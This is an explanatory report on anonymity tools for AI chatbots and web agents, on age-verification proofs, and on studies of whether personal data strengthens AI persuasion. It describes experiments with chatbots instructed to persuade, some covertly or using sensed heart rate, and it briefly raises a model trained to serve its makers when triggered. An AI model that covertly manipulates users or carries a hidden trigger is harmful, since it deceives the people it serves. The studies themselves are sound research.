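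Hoepman, in *Two Faces of Blindness*, points out that people often confuse two properties of blind signatures: the signer does not see the message, and the signer cannot later tell in which session it made a given signature. Alice depends on the second property, because her serial number is random and would reveal nothing about her by itself.

Real keys have 2,048 bits or more. Real systems also sign a hashed and padded version of the serial number, because otherwise anyone could forge a token by picking a signature and using its cube as the serial number. The service keeps a list of spent serial numbers so that nobody can use one twice. The IETF has standardised the method as part of the Privacy Pass protocol. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that signing a token took 2.69 milliseconds and checking one took 37 microseconds, so the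 computing time is trivial.

The cryptography hides Alice only among the other people who hold tokens. If she is the only customer that day, the issuer knows whose token it is. An issuer could also cheat by signing her tokens with a key it uses for nobody else, so her device has to check that everyone gets the same public key.

### A new key for every chat

The Open Anonymity Project has built a chatbot service, OA Chat, on these tokens, which it calls tickets. The Open Anonymity Project's *Open Anonymity Station* sets out how a user gets from a ticket to a conversation:

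1. She collects blind-signed tickets from an issuer.
2. Her browser hands tickets to a "station", a server that can obtain access keys from an AI service.
3. The station checks the tickets, which do not tell it who she is, and returns a short-lived key.
4. Her browser uses the key to send prompts to the AI service directly.

The station buys access through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many different models, so OpenAI or Anthropic deals with a key that belongs to no named user. The prompts do not pass through the station. This matters to Liu, who criticises intermediaries that read everything because they become another place where information about users collects.

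Many commercial services sit between users and AI companies. Pham and colleagues list Duck.ai and Venice among the proxies that forward prompts after removing details such as the IP address. Users have to trust, without formal proof, that the proxy does not mishandle what it reads. According to the app description in the Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat*, users need not trust any part of the project's infrastructure. A separate program, running on hardware designed to prove which code it runs, checks that stations use the promised privacy settings.

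Each chat session gets a new key, and the user's history is stored only in her browser. According to the project, someone watching 100 requests could not tell whether they came from 100 people or from one. That slightly overstates the protection, because messages in the same session share a key. Buterin would also hide the user's IP address by adding a mixnet, which sends messages through several relays to conceal where they started.

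The project openly says that it does not hide prompts from the AI company, so anyone who sees a prompt and recognises the user's writing or interests could identify them. Pham and colleagues traced some anonymised conversations back to the people who wrote them from the text alone.

### Paying for anonymous requests

A university currently pays for OA Chat's users. A commercial service would have to charge them, and card payments would reveal their names. In February 2026, Davide Crapis and Buterin proposed a way to avoid this in *ZK API Usage Credits*. In their example, a user deposits 100 digital dollars once and then makes 500 chatbot requests that the company cannot link to her or to each other.

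Her device creates a secret number $k$ and registers a hash of it on a blockchain along with the deposit $D$. Each request uses a numbered ticket, starting from $i = 0$. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so each ticket reserves a maximum price $C_{max}$, and the company refunds whatever the answer did not cost. With each request, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof that it belongs to some registered depositor and that the money covers the ticket:

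$$(i+1) \cdot C_{max} \le D + R$$

Here $R$ is the total of her refunds so far. The proof hides $k$, $i$ and $R$, so the company learns that someone has paid but not who.

Refunds let a deposit cover far more requests. Buterin reports that he needs a budget of more than $5 to make a request through OpenRouter, although the average request costs him about a cent. With a $100 deposit and a $5 maximum, a user without refunds would run out after 20 requests. With refunds, the same formula allows about 9,500 requests at a cent each.

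The scheme also has to stop people from using a ticket twice, even though the company does not know who they are. For each ticket, the device calculates a secret slope $a$ from $k$ and $i$. It hashes the message to get a number $x$ and sends $x$ along with

$$y = k + a \cdot x$$

This is one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at $k$. One point isn't enough to find $k$, but if the user attaches the same ticket to a different message, she reveals a second point on the line, and anyone can then work out $k$ and claim her deposit. If $k = 7$ and $a = 3$, for example, a message with $x = 2$ gives $y = 13$, and another with $x = 5$ gives $y = 22$. The slope between these points is 3, so the line crosses the axis at 7. Each request includes a hash of $a$, which lets the company detect a reused ticket.

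Other kinds of abuse need a different penalty. If a user asks for help building a weapon, for example, the company can destroy a separate deposit called the policy stake. It cannot keep the money, so it gains nothing from false accusations, and it must record each penalty publicly. The user remains anonymous, but the proposal assumes that the company reads her prompts, which it must do to enforce the penalty.

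### What payments and timing give away

The proposal drew a long discussion on the Ethereum research forum, including several good objections. One participant in *ZK API Usage Credits* pointed out that the deposit is public. If Alice bought her digital dollars from an exchange that checked her passport, the exchange can connect her to a private AI service before she uses it. Timing is also a risk, as it is with freshly fetched credentials, because a new anonymous user who appears a few minutes after her deposit is probably Alice. The participant suggested using a further proof to hide the link between depositor and account.

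The refund can also identify her, because it shows the company exactly what each answer cost. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, omarespejel, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, added that the company providing the answers sees the length of each one, the delay before the first word and the speed of the rest. Over many requests, software could group these patterns by user. As support, omarespejel cites a real flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running AI models. When two prompts began with the same text, the program reused work and started answering sooner. The delay revealed almost perfectly whether two requests shared as few as eight tokens, or word fragments. The developers fixed the flaw. However, it revealed shared text, and omarespejel offers no test that sorts real chatbot users by timing.

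omarespejel would drop refunds and sell answers in fixed sizes, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so that every purchase of one size looks the same. Users would pay an estimated 20 to 40 percent more for tokens they never use. Buterin put his own extra cost without refunds at about 100 times, because some requests take a hundred tokens of reasoning and others take a hundred thousand. Both estimates could be right for different users. Fixed sizes would suit short chats much better than long research tasks.

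Review also revealed a plain mistake in an alternative version of the scheme, where the company kept each user's refund total in encrypted form and returned it to her after every request. She sent the same encrypted number back with her next request, so the company could link the two requests without decrypting anything. omarespejel demonstrated this in a simulation, and Crapis changed the design so that the number looks different each time.

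Other participants worried that a user could cheat the company by making nine requests and then deliberately spending a ticket twice, so as to reclaim her deposit before the company collected its money. One participant doubted that anyone wanted the system, since people who care about privacy can run a model on their own computer. Another replied that hardware for a top model costs around $50,000.

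Buterin accepts that prompts and timing will expose people to some extent. He would add mixnets and a small model on the user's device that removes personal details from prompts. He argues that even if a company links 80 percent of someone's requests, the other 20 percent stay anonymous. That is a fair defence of partial privacy, but partial privacy gives less protection against persuasion, because a company that can link 80 percent of Alice's requests has a detailed profile of her, and she can't choose which requests it misses.

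### Credentials for AI agents

If Alice sends an AI agent to order a pizza, the agent visits the pizzeria's website from a data centre that it shares with thousands of other people's agents. Cloudflare's engineers explain that when one of those agents attacks a site, the site usually blocks the source, which also blocks everyone else's agents. The site could instead identify the person behind each agent, but anonymous credentials would let it limit what each person's agent does without learning who that person is.

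Ordinary blind-signed tokens could do part of this. The company that runs the agents might give each user 100 tokens an hour, one per request. But every 1,000 tokens require exchanging about 500 kilobytes of data, and nobody can cancel a token once it is issued. Cloudflare is working on two replacements. In one, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a user receives a single credential and her software derives up to a fixed number of unlinkable tokens from it. A server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 separate tokens of a fast type. But checking each use takes longer, at 740 microseconds instead of 57.

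Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) hold a hidden balance. The user's software proves that the balance is high enough, and the site returns a new credential with a lower balance. If the request appears to be part of an attack, the site returns nothing, and the user cannot continue. In Cloudflare's demonstration, an agent receives three credits and spends one each time it fetches a pizza menu.

These credentials could also keep data from a seller's AI persuader. A shop's sales chatbot could check that an agent has a valid credential, but could not use the credential to recognise a customer who gave in to a hard sell last month. The credential does not protect Alice from manipulation by the company that runs her agent, because she logs in there and the company sees everything she asks the agent to do.

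Sites may also turn anonymous agents away. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system for web agents based on Privacy Pass and ARC. The April version acknowledges that the system cannot support lists of banned users or audits of an agent's behaviour, because these require knowing who is responsible. A site that relies on such lists has good reason to require a login. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that AI companies can have strong technical privacy guarantees and still prevent misuse, using tools such as encryption and hardware that proves which program it runs. This approach would protect a conversation from prying, but it does not require the user to be anonymous.

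### What people can use today

Privacy Pass is the only part of this in large-scale use. Cloudflare has used it since 2019 and handles billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of one of the company's posts. Apple has issued similar tokens to its users since 2022. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) praises these for keeping visits unlinkable, but objects that they work only on devices whose manufacturer keeps control of the software. Billions of tokens a day show that the cryptography is efficient and reliable, but they are weak evidence of demand for anonymous chatbots, because both systems help websites manage traffic.

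OA Chat is open to the public and free for now. Liu, Chi and their supervisors use it every day. Liu and Chi report enthusiastic messages from early users but do not say how many people use it. OpenGradient, a company that removes users' identities when they use ChatGPT, Claude and other models through its service, advertises more than 25,000 users. Even if that marketing figure is accurate, it is very small compared with the audience of any leading chatbot.

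The payment scheme from Crapis and Buterin is still a proposal. Developers have built a demonstration of most of it, but they left out the anonymous penalties for overuse because these would have made the proofs slower and more complex. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* proposes a simpler system that uses blind signatures to separate a customer's payment from the key she uses. ARC was still a draft standard in 2026, ACT was under discussion at the IETF when Cloudflare described it, and Rescorla and Barnes's system is also a draft.

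### Memory and the single conversation

With fresh sessions, users also lose the chatbot memory that many of them value. Liu proposes keeping that memory on the user's side. A model on Alice's device, or in sealed hardware elsewhere, would store detailed information about her and handle most of her requests. Liu compares this model to a billionaire's secretary, who knows about the divorce and the bank balance but mentions neither when booking a flight. For requests that needed a stronger model, Alice's model would send it an anonymous question with as little context as possible.

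This is the most attractive version of the idea, because it offers both personal service and privacy. But the secretary has to be a capable model. Buterin tried this in spring 2026 with a 35-billion-parameter model on a laptop. It was fast enough and did well on routine work, but it failed at a hard programming task, which he then took to Claude. In another test, it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometres, when the true figure is 2,768. A model that makes such mistakes will sometimes misjudge which details are safe to send.

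Other methods would hide the prompt itself from the company. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but Buterin notes that any model small enough to run this way is also small enough to run at home. Sealed hardware is much faster, and Buterin would use it, though he warns that researchers break it "all the time". Pham and colleagues add that such methods often work only with particular models or providers.

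Withholding personal data doesn't make a model honest. One of Buterin's worries is that a model's makers could train it to serve their interests when a certain trigger appears, and such a model could do that on his own laptop with no internet connection. A company can also learn from its chatbot's users as a group, even if they are anonymous. If a sales pitch works on thousands of strangers, the company can try it on the next one without knowing anything about her.

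A persuader can collect a lot of personal data in one conversation. Suppose an advertiser has paid for a chatbot to recommend its loans. Alice connects with a new cryptographic key, reveals no name or history, and asks how to get by until the end of the month. The chatbot can ask what she owes, whether she has told her family and what worries her most, and it can use each answer in its next message.

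## The case that required proofs increase identification

Many websites never asked for a passport scan, which is the alternative to an age proof in the case for withholding data. Suppose Alice has used such a site for years without giving her name or age, and a new law requires it to check that she is an adult. She now has to get a credential, and the site gets information about her that it didn't have before.

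Such laws are spreading. About half of US states have one, according to the EFF. In the UK, age checks now extend well beyond pornography. Open Rights Group's *Sign the open letter to DSIT on regulating age assurance* names Bluesky, Reddit and Grindr, and adds that platforms are also restricting features such as direct messages. Techdirt's *438 Experts Said Age Verification Is Dangerous* reported that 438 security and privacy researchers from 32 countries signed an open letter in early March 2026 warning about age verification. They argued that people would have to prove their age online for routine activities that require no proof offline, and that the systems for checking it would invite surveillance. They wanted governments to pause until scientists agreed on the effects. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA, 2026), the industry's trade body, answered them point by point.

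### More requests, and larger ones

Showing ID to a website is a lot of trouble for many visitors. If a wallet reduces that to a tap, W3C TAG expects sites to ask for ID when they otherwise would not have. The EFF imagines someone who shows a physical ID two or three times a week having to prove her age to several websites and apps every day.

W3C TAG's main example is Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, which links a 12-digit number to fingerprints and iris scans. The government introduced it to give people access to public services such as welfare and food assistance. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let private organisations use it, but in 2025 the government opened it to any entity. Aadhaar was optional in law, yet employers and others often refused to deal with people who would not use it. The example is good evidence of how organisations behave once identification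 is easy to demand, but weak evidence of what a proof leaks, because an Aadhaar number is the opposite of an unlinkable proof.

The British experience is weaker evidence, because platforms there added checks to comply with a law, whatever the checks cost. But a convenient tool can also make such a law easier to propose. In July 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a proposal for a social media ban that would rely on the EU's age-verification app. She had earlier called the app technically ready. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, disputes that. This political version of the argument is more convincing than the commercial one, because a company that asks for proof too often loses visitors, while a law applies to its competitors too.

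Sites can also ask for too much at once, since a proof does not limit what they request. The EFF says that in places without comprehensive privacy laws, little restricts what a verifier may ask for.

The EU plans to make sites register the attributes they intend to request, and wallets will reject any request that goes further. In *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets*, Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues (2026) point out that a site can register for more than it needs, and that with potentially hundreds of thousands of sites in the system, nobody will be able to check them all. Registration does stop a site from quietly widening its requests later, but someone still has to decide what the site may ask for in the first place. The Open Technology Institute, which supports zero-knowledge proofs for age checks, wants policymakers to settle who may request one, according to Biometric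 Update's *Complexity, lack of standards holding back confidence in Zero-Knowledge Proofs*.

Celi and colleagues warn that a site can learn what a single proof hides by asking for proofs repeatedly. Suppose Alice, born on 14 March 2002, proves on 1 March 2027 that she is under 25, to get a discount, and on 1 April that she is over 25. If she was logged in both times, the site now knows her date of birth to within a month. Although both proofs worked correctly, the site has learned about 10 of the 15 bits that the full date would have revealed.

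### Control over the credential

Websites usually accept credentials from only a few issuers they trust, so those issuers gain power over who can use the web. Celi and colleagues give the example of a driver whose licence is suspended over an unpaid fine and who then fails checks on sites unrelated to driving. The EFF fears that authoritarian governments would press issuers to cut off particular people. W3C TAG compares this with online payments, where a few companies have used their position to refuse business from sex workers and from sellers of legal drugs and video games.

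In *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification* (2025), Steven Bellovin, an emeritus professor of computer science at Columbia University, shows how even a very private system could become a general identity document. He considers the technical problem largely solved and the legal, economic and social ones possibly insurmountable. His design uses credentials developed by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya. An identity provider checks a user's documents and issues a primary credential. The user can then obtain any number of subcredentials, which nobody can link to each other or to the primary one.

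To discourage lending, the design lets anyone who holds the private key of a subcredential work out the key of the primary credential. That deters Alice only if her primary credential is valuable. If it only proves her age, she may not care who else has it. The designers would therefore want it to do more, such as open bank accounts or prove vaccinations, and whoever revoked it would take all of that away at once. Bellovin accepts that revocation is necessary, because phones get lost and stolen.

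Newer schemes weaken this argument. Longfellow ties a credential to the secure chip in one phone, which prevents copying without making the credential more valuable. But governments may want to widen its use for other reasons. According to EDRi, Belgium is considering requiring people to give their legal identity to use social media, and Austria is considering the same for video platforms. Once most people have a wallet, asking for their identity instead of proof that they are over 18 requires very little new technology.

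### People without documents

Celi and colleagues cite a figure of around 850 million people without formal identification. Bellovin describes a less extreme case, an older American called Chris who doesn't drive and lives with an adult child in the countryside. To get a photo ID, Chris needs an old birth certificate, perhaps from another state, and a lift of 80 kilometres or more to the issuing office. If Chris wants the ID to view pornography, Chris has to explain that to the child who is driving. Even with the ID, Chris may only have a shared family computer or one in a public library, neither of which is a good place to keep a private key.

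W3C TAG suggests that systems could make valid credentials fail occasionally so that websites always keep another way in, though it concedes that the alternative may be much less private. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), from KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, finds that no single source of age information is enough and that many of the most private methods are not widely available. People who cannot use a wallet would then have to use something like a face scan or an uploaded document. The burden of identification would fall most heavily on people who already have trouble with documents.

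### The industry's reply

The AVPA thinks its critics mistake badly designed systems for the only possible ones. Corby, its executive director, wrote in response to the EFF: "A badly baked cake does not mean its ingredients are defective." The association favours "double-blind" checks, in which the age-checking company doesn't know which site Alice is visiting and the site doesn't know who she is. It also says that governments don't have to be the issuers, and that people without documents could use a payment card, an email address, a phone number or a facial age estimate.

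The AVPA relies on audits against two international standards to show that a system works as promised. ISO/IEC 27566-1, a framework for age assurance, appeared in December 2025 (ISO, 2025), and ISO/IEC 27565, guidelines on zero-knowledge proofs, followed in February 2026 (ISO, 2026). Biometric Update's *AVPA academics advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech* reported that supporters of age assurance have also called for separating the roles of the companies involved.

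Independent audits would catch some bad systems, but these standards leave much optional. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The April 2025 draft of 27565 from ISO (2025) uses "shall" to forbid verifiers from linking proofs to each other, but only "should" for keeping the issuer from learning which verifier a credential is for and for limiting what verifiers collect. The contents list of the final version from ISO (2026) still has headings for all of these, but a chapter that the draft called "requirements" is now called "considerations". The text of 27566-1 from ISO (2025) has sections on data minimisation and on avoiding additions to a person's digital footprint. The parts on methods and on measuring performance are still in development, according to AVPA's *ISO/IEC 27566-1*.

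Audits also need records. Bellovin expects identity providers to keep logs with names, addresses, ages and the documents people showed. His cryptographic design prevents anyone from matching these logs to later uses, but IP addresses could still connect them. Under the IETF standard for salted-hash credentials, issuers and verifiers should not store credentials after use, but they may do so when a legal audit requires it.

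The AVPA's answer on exclusion also works against its answer on privacy, because a phone number, an email address or a payment card lets a company match a person with data it has bought. Having many issuers can also reveal personal information. In the IETF's example, a drug rehabilitation centre issues vaccine credentials, and anyone who sees the issuer's name can guess something about the holder's past. A group of issuers could avoid this by sharing one name.

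Corby is right that the tracking the EFF fears depends on design, but better design does not stop sites from asking for proof more often or give Chris a birth certificate. W3C TAG likewise warns that even a perfectly designed credential system would create new opportunities for harm.

### Can the issuer track every use?

In August 2026 the EFF wrote that the issuer of an age token "could track every time that credential is used". Corby replied that a properly designed system can prevent this. Whether the issuer can track use depends on what it sees during a check and what it could recognise afterwards.

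The EFF's claim is plainly true if Alice has to fetch a new token for each site and tell the issuer which site it is for. The ISO draft warns that this arrangement could let the issuer act as "Big Brother". The claim is also true if the site contacts the issuer at every visit to check whether her credential is still valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the need for these checks.

With salted hashes, the issuer sees nothing at the moment of use, because Alice's phone deals with the site directly. But as EDRi warns, even with single-use copies, the issuer could later trace any use if the site had kept the record and handed it over, willingly or under a court order.

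Blind-signed tokens, BBS, Longfellow and Crescent prevent this. Even an issuer with all of a site's records would find nothing in the proofs to match with Alice.

| Design | Can the issuer track uses alone? | Can it do so with the site's records? |
|---|---|---|
| Token fetched for a named site | Yes | Yes |
| Validity check with the issuer at every use | Yes | Yes |
| Salted hashes, reused or single-use | No | Yes |
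| Blind-signed tokens | No | No |
| BBS or Camenisch-Lysyanskaya credentials | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proofs over ordinary signatures | No | No |
| Any of these in an app the issuer controls | Yes, if the app reports back | Yes, if the app reports back |

The "no" entries cover only the proof itself. IP addresses and timing can still identify Alice, so Bellovin would have her fetch credentials through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. His design also uses a second organisation to turn each subcredential into a certificate that ordinary browsers accept. This organisation must be independent of the identity provider, because together they would know too much.

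The EFF's claim is therefore wrong about zero-knowledge proofs in general, but much closer to the truth about the EU's age-verification app. Under the Commission's specification, according to EDRi, apps "should" support zero-knowledge proofs, but issuers "shall" support single-use copies. The EFF reports that the proofs are so far enabled only in a demonstration version. The specification also recommends that the issuer provide the app, and the app could then report each use no matter how good the proof was.

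Corby compares this last risk with the messaging app Signal, whose makers could in theory alter it to break its promise of secrecy. But outsiders can inspect Signal's phone code, whereas EDRi says Denmark's age-verification app includes phone code they cannot inspect. People can also switch messengers more easily than governments. Untraceability is a design choice, but other people make it for Alice.

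### What the site knows afterwards

A chatbot service that starts accepting an "over 18" proof collects less identity data if it used to demand a passport, but more if it used to ask for nothing. An untraceable proof adds very little, and knowing that a user is an adult would hardly help anyone manipulate them.

The larger increase comes from trying to stop cheating. In an example from the ISO draft, a 12-year-old in San Francisco opens an account on a site for adults and relays its age check to her uncle in Paris, whose laptop supplies a valid proof. The site stores the result, so she never needs him again. According to the draft, no software-only solution can prevent this, whatever kind of zero-knowledge proof the site uses. One countermeasure in the draft is to tie the proof to an identifier that lets the site recognise the user, which removes much of the anonymity the proof provided.

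Other countermeasures have a similar effect. Bellovin warns that if sites check age only once per account, adults will sell their logins to minors. The AVPA recommends regular repeat checks, and proposes looking for unusual patterns of use to catch people who hide their location. These measures give services a reason to keep accounts and study how people behave. Accounts also let a company connect Alice's conversations over several months, which would help a manipulator far more than knowing her age.

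Requiring proofs would change little for ChatGPT, because most of its users already have accounts. The change could be much larger for an anonymous service like OA Chat. If a law required OA Chat to check ages, it could ask for a fresh zero-knowledge proof at the start of each session without learning who anyone was. But if phone numbers and payment cards were the only options, because of the law or the available wallets, it would have to start identifying its users.

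## Does personal data make AI persuasion stronger?

In a very large set of experiments, facts about the person in the chat added very little to a chatbot's persuasive power, though supporters of selective disclosure and critics of required proofs both assume that a persuader gains something by knowing about Alice. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025, traces most of that power to how developers train and instruct the chatbot.

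### What supplied data added

The team recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Each rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models, and then rated the statements again. The team instructed the model to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. To measure persuasion, the team compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

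Some of the models also had personal data, which the team used in three ways:

1. It put the participant's first rating, and their own written reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
2. It trained models on examples that included people's ratings, their reasons and nine facts about them, such as age, gender and party.
3. It had a second model choose among several draft replies at each turn. This second model had all of the same data, and picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive.

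Across the three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Comparable conversations without the data shifted opinions by 8.5 points, so a persuader that lost all this data would keep about 95 percent of its effect.

A proof of age would probably remove even less than that. Much of what the models received was the participant's opinion and the reasons for it. In two of the three methods, age was only one of nine background facts.

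Other changes mattered far more than personal data. A prompt telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence beat the basic prompt ("Be as persuasive as you can") by 2.29 points, about five times the gain from personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a shift of 10.60 points with the information prompt and 8.34 with the basic one. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart.

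Some of the prompts drew on psychological theories of persuasion. Moral reframing argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing encourages people to talk about their experiences. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

The models seem to have persuaded people through the amount of information they gave. Under the information prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. On average, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion, though this correlation comes from only a handful of prompts and its strength is very uncertain. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is a reason to worry about manipulation.

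### The 81 percent figure

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people in the US debated either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

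Compared with human opponents who had no personal data, GPT-4 with these six facts raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent afterwards by 81.2 percent. This figure combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the facts, so it doesn't measure the effect of personal data alone.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
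| Human without data | Reference | |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The effect of the data is the difference between the last two rows. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, an increase of 48.7 percent. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). P is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the data made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that this value came from a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, and the interval for the increase runs from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. They now accept that this comparison alone cannot establish that personal data gave GPT-4 an advantage.

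Salvi and colleagues also express their main result as a win rate. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human without it 64.4 percent of the time. The same conversion gives GPT-4 with data a win rate of about 60 percent against GPT-4 without it, with an interval from 49 to 69 percent, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

The data may still have helped. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its wide interval includes the small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found, and would also include a much larger one. The two studies are therefore compatible, though the estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues is far more precise.

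Later papers have sometimes misstated the comparison. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes it correctly in its introduction, but its methods section treats the 81.2 percent as a rise in the probability of persuasion "with personalization" and uses that figure to set its sample size. In its own experiment, 835 participants read texts on ten political questions. GPT-4's tailored texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. Because every model in the study tailored its texts to each reader, the results cannot show whether the tailoring helped.

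*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues that has the same gap. In the first three, all the chatbots tailored their answers to people's political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot did not tailor its answers, and found no significant difference.

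*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with a total of 1,788 participants. Messages that ChatGPT wrote to match a reader's psychological profile had significantly more influence than messages without such matching. This is evidence that tailoring helps, though the studies tested written messages that readers could not answer.

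### When tailoring fails or backfires

Yazan and colleagues tested tailored persuasion on a topic participants could not already have an opinion about, an invented city called Harborview that was planning flood barriers. They told 407 people that experts recommended setting money aside for the risks. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same set of arguments for everyone. For some participants, it explained the arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used praise and emojis.

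The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either tailoring or warmth made it less persuasive, but adding both made it about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored version. In every version, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, so the assistant didn't need to know anything about them to change their minds.

But the tailoring in this experiment was unusually blunt. The assistant said it would tailor its explanations to the user's background, then named that background. A competent manipulator would use the information without mentioning it.

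*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether tailoring charity appeals to the reader gets people to give money. Each participant read six short social media posts for real cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some to a very different person, and some to no one in particular.

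In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly tailored posts raised more than generic ones. They received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Wrongly tailored posts received 11.0 percent, about the same as generic ones. In both experiments, readers rated the AI's wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive than its generic ones.

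The AI's posts were identical in the two experiments, so better tailoring by the AI cannot explain the new gain. People trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts in the first experiment, while ordinary Americans wrote them for others like themselves in the second. The gain may have come from the change in human posts, the different participants or chance.

The penalty for wrong tailoring is relevant to the case for withholding data. If Alice hides her traits and a company guesses them incorrectly, its message could persuade her less than a generic one would. How often this would happen depends on how accurately models infer traits from what people type.

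### Weeks of contact

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, and a chatbot that someone uses every day might be more persuasive. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and recruited people to use it. Participants who already had a favourite chatbot brought a document from that chatbot describing their preferences. Everyone used the new assistant for four weeks before the experiment began.

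The researchers divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group, the assistant quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was an opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end of the eight weeks, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

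Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points, while quiet persuasion shifted them by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

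One reason is that the quiet assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. Even for those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A few sentences in an answer about something else are a weak argument. Even so, users in this group were more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

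This study compared covert and open persuasion without varying how much the assistant knew. Both kinds of persuasion also relied on one fact about each user, their existing opinion, which a chatbot must know to argue against it. Still, an assistant with weeks of contact and a document about the user's preferences had much less effect than one sustained argument.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) varied what personal information the chatbot had. For five days, 992 people talked to one of three chatbots about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The first chatbot kept summaries of earlier sessions, the second had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, life events and hobbies, and the third had neither.

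People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. In a test with a bonus at stake, personalisation did not make them accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions for using a household object, although the memory group may have accepted more of the plausible ones. After the first session, both groups with personalised chatbots were less inclined to follow their chatbot's advice. The memory chatbot had no stored memories yet, so the likely cause is the instruction to personalise, which both chatbots had, rather than the data.

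These chatbots gave advice and had no hidden goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about manipulation. However, people revealed more about themselves each day, and the number of personal details grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. This finding was exploratory, but if it holds up, stored memory may encourage people to share more personal details.

### Adapting to a heartbeat

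The largest effects in recent work come from a very small study of a different kind of data, heart rate and pupil size. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured both. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of these conversations, the chatbot received the readings at every turn. Participants learned this only halfway through.

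When people didn't know about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale if it had the readings. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with sensing. People moved at least one point towards its side in 53 percent of conversations with sensing and 26 percent of those without, and the estimated odds of such a move were 3.2 times as high with sensing. Once people knew about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but those conversations always came last, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the smaller gap.

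The researchers changed two things at once. They gave the sensing chatbot both the readings and an instruction to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt, while the other chatbot received neither.

An earlier trial suggests that the readings did change what the chatbot wrote. Judges who did not know which version they were seeing reported emotional adaptation in almost every judgement when the model had both the readings and the instruction, compared with 15 percent when it had the instruction alone. But that trial measured how replies looked, not whether they persuaded anyone. In the main study, the sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, a style that might be more persuasive regardless of a person's pulse.

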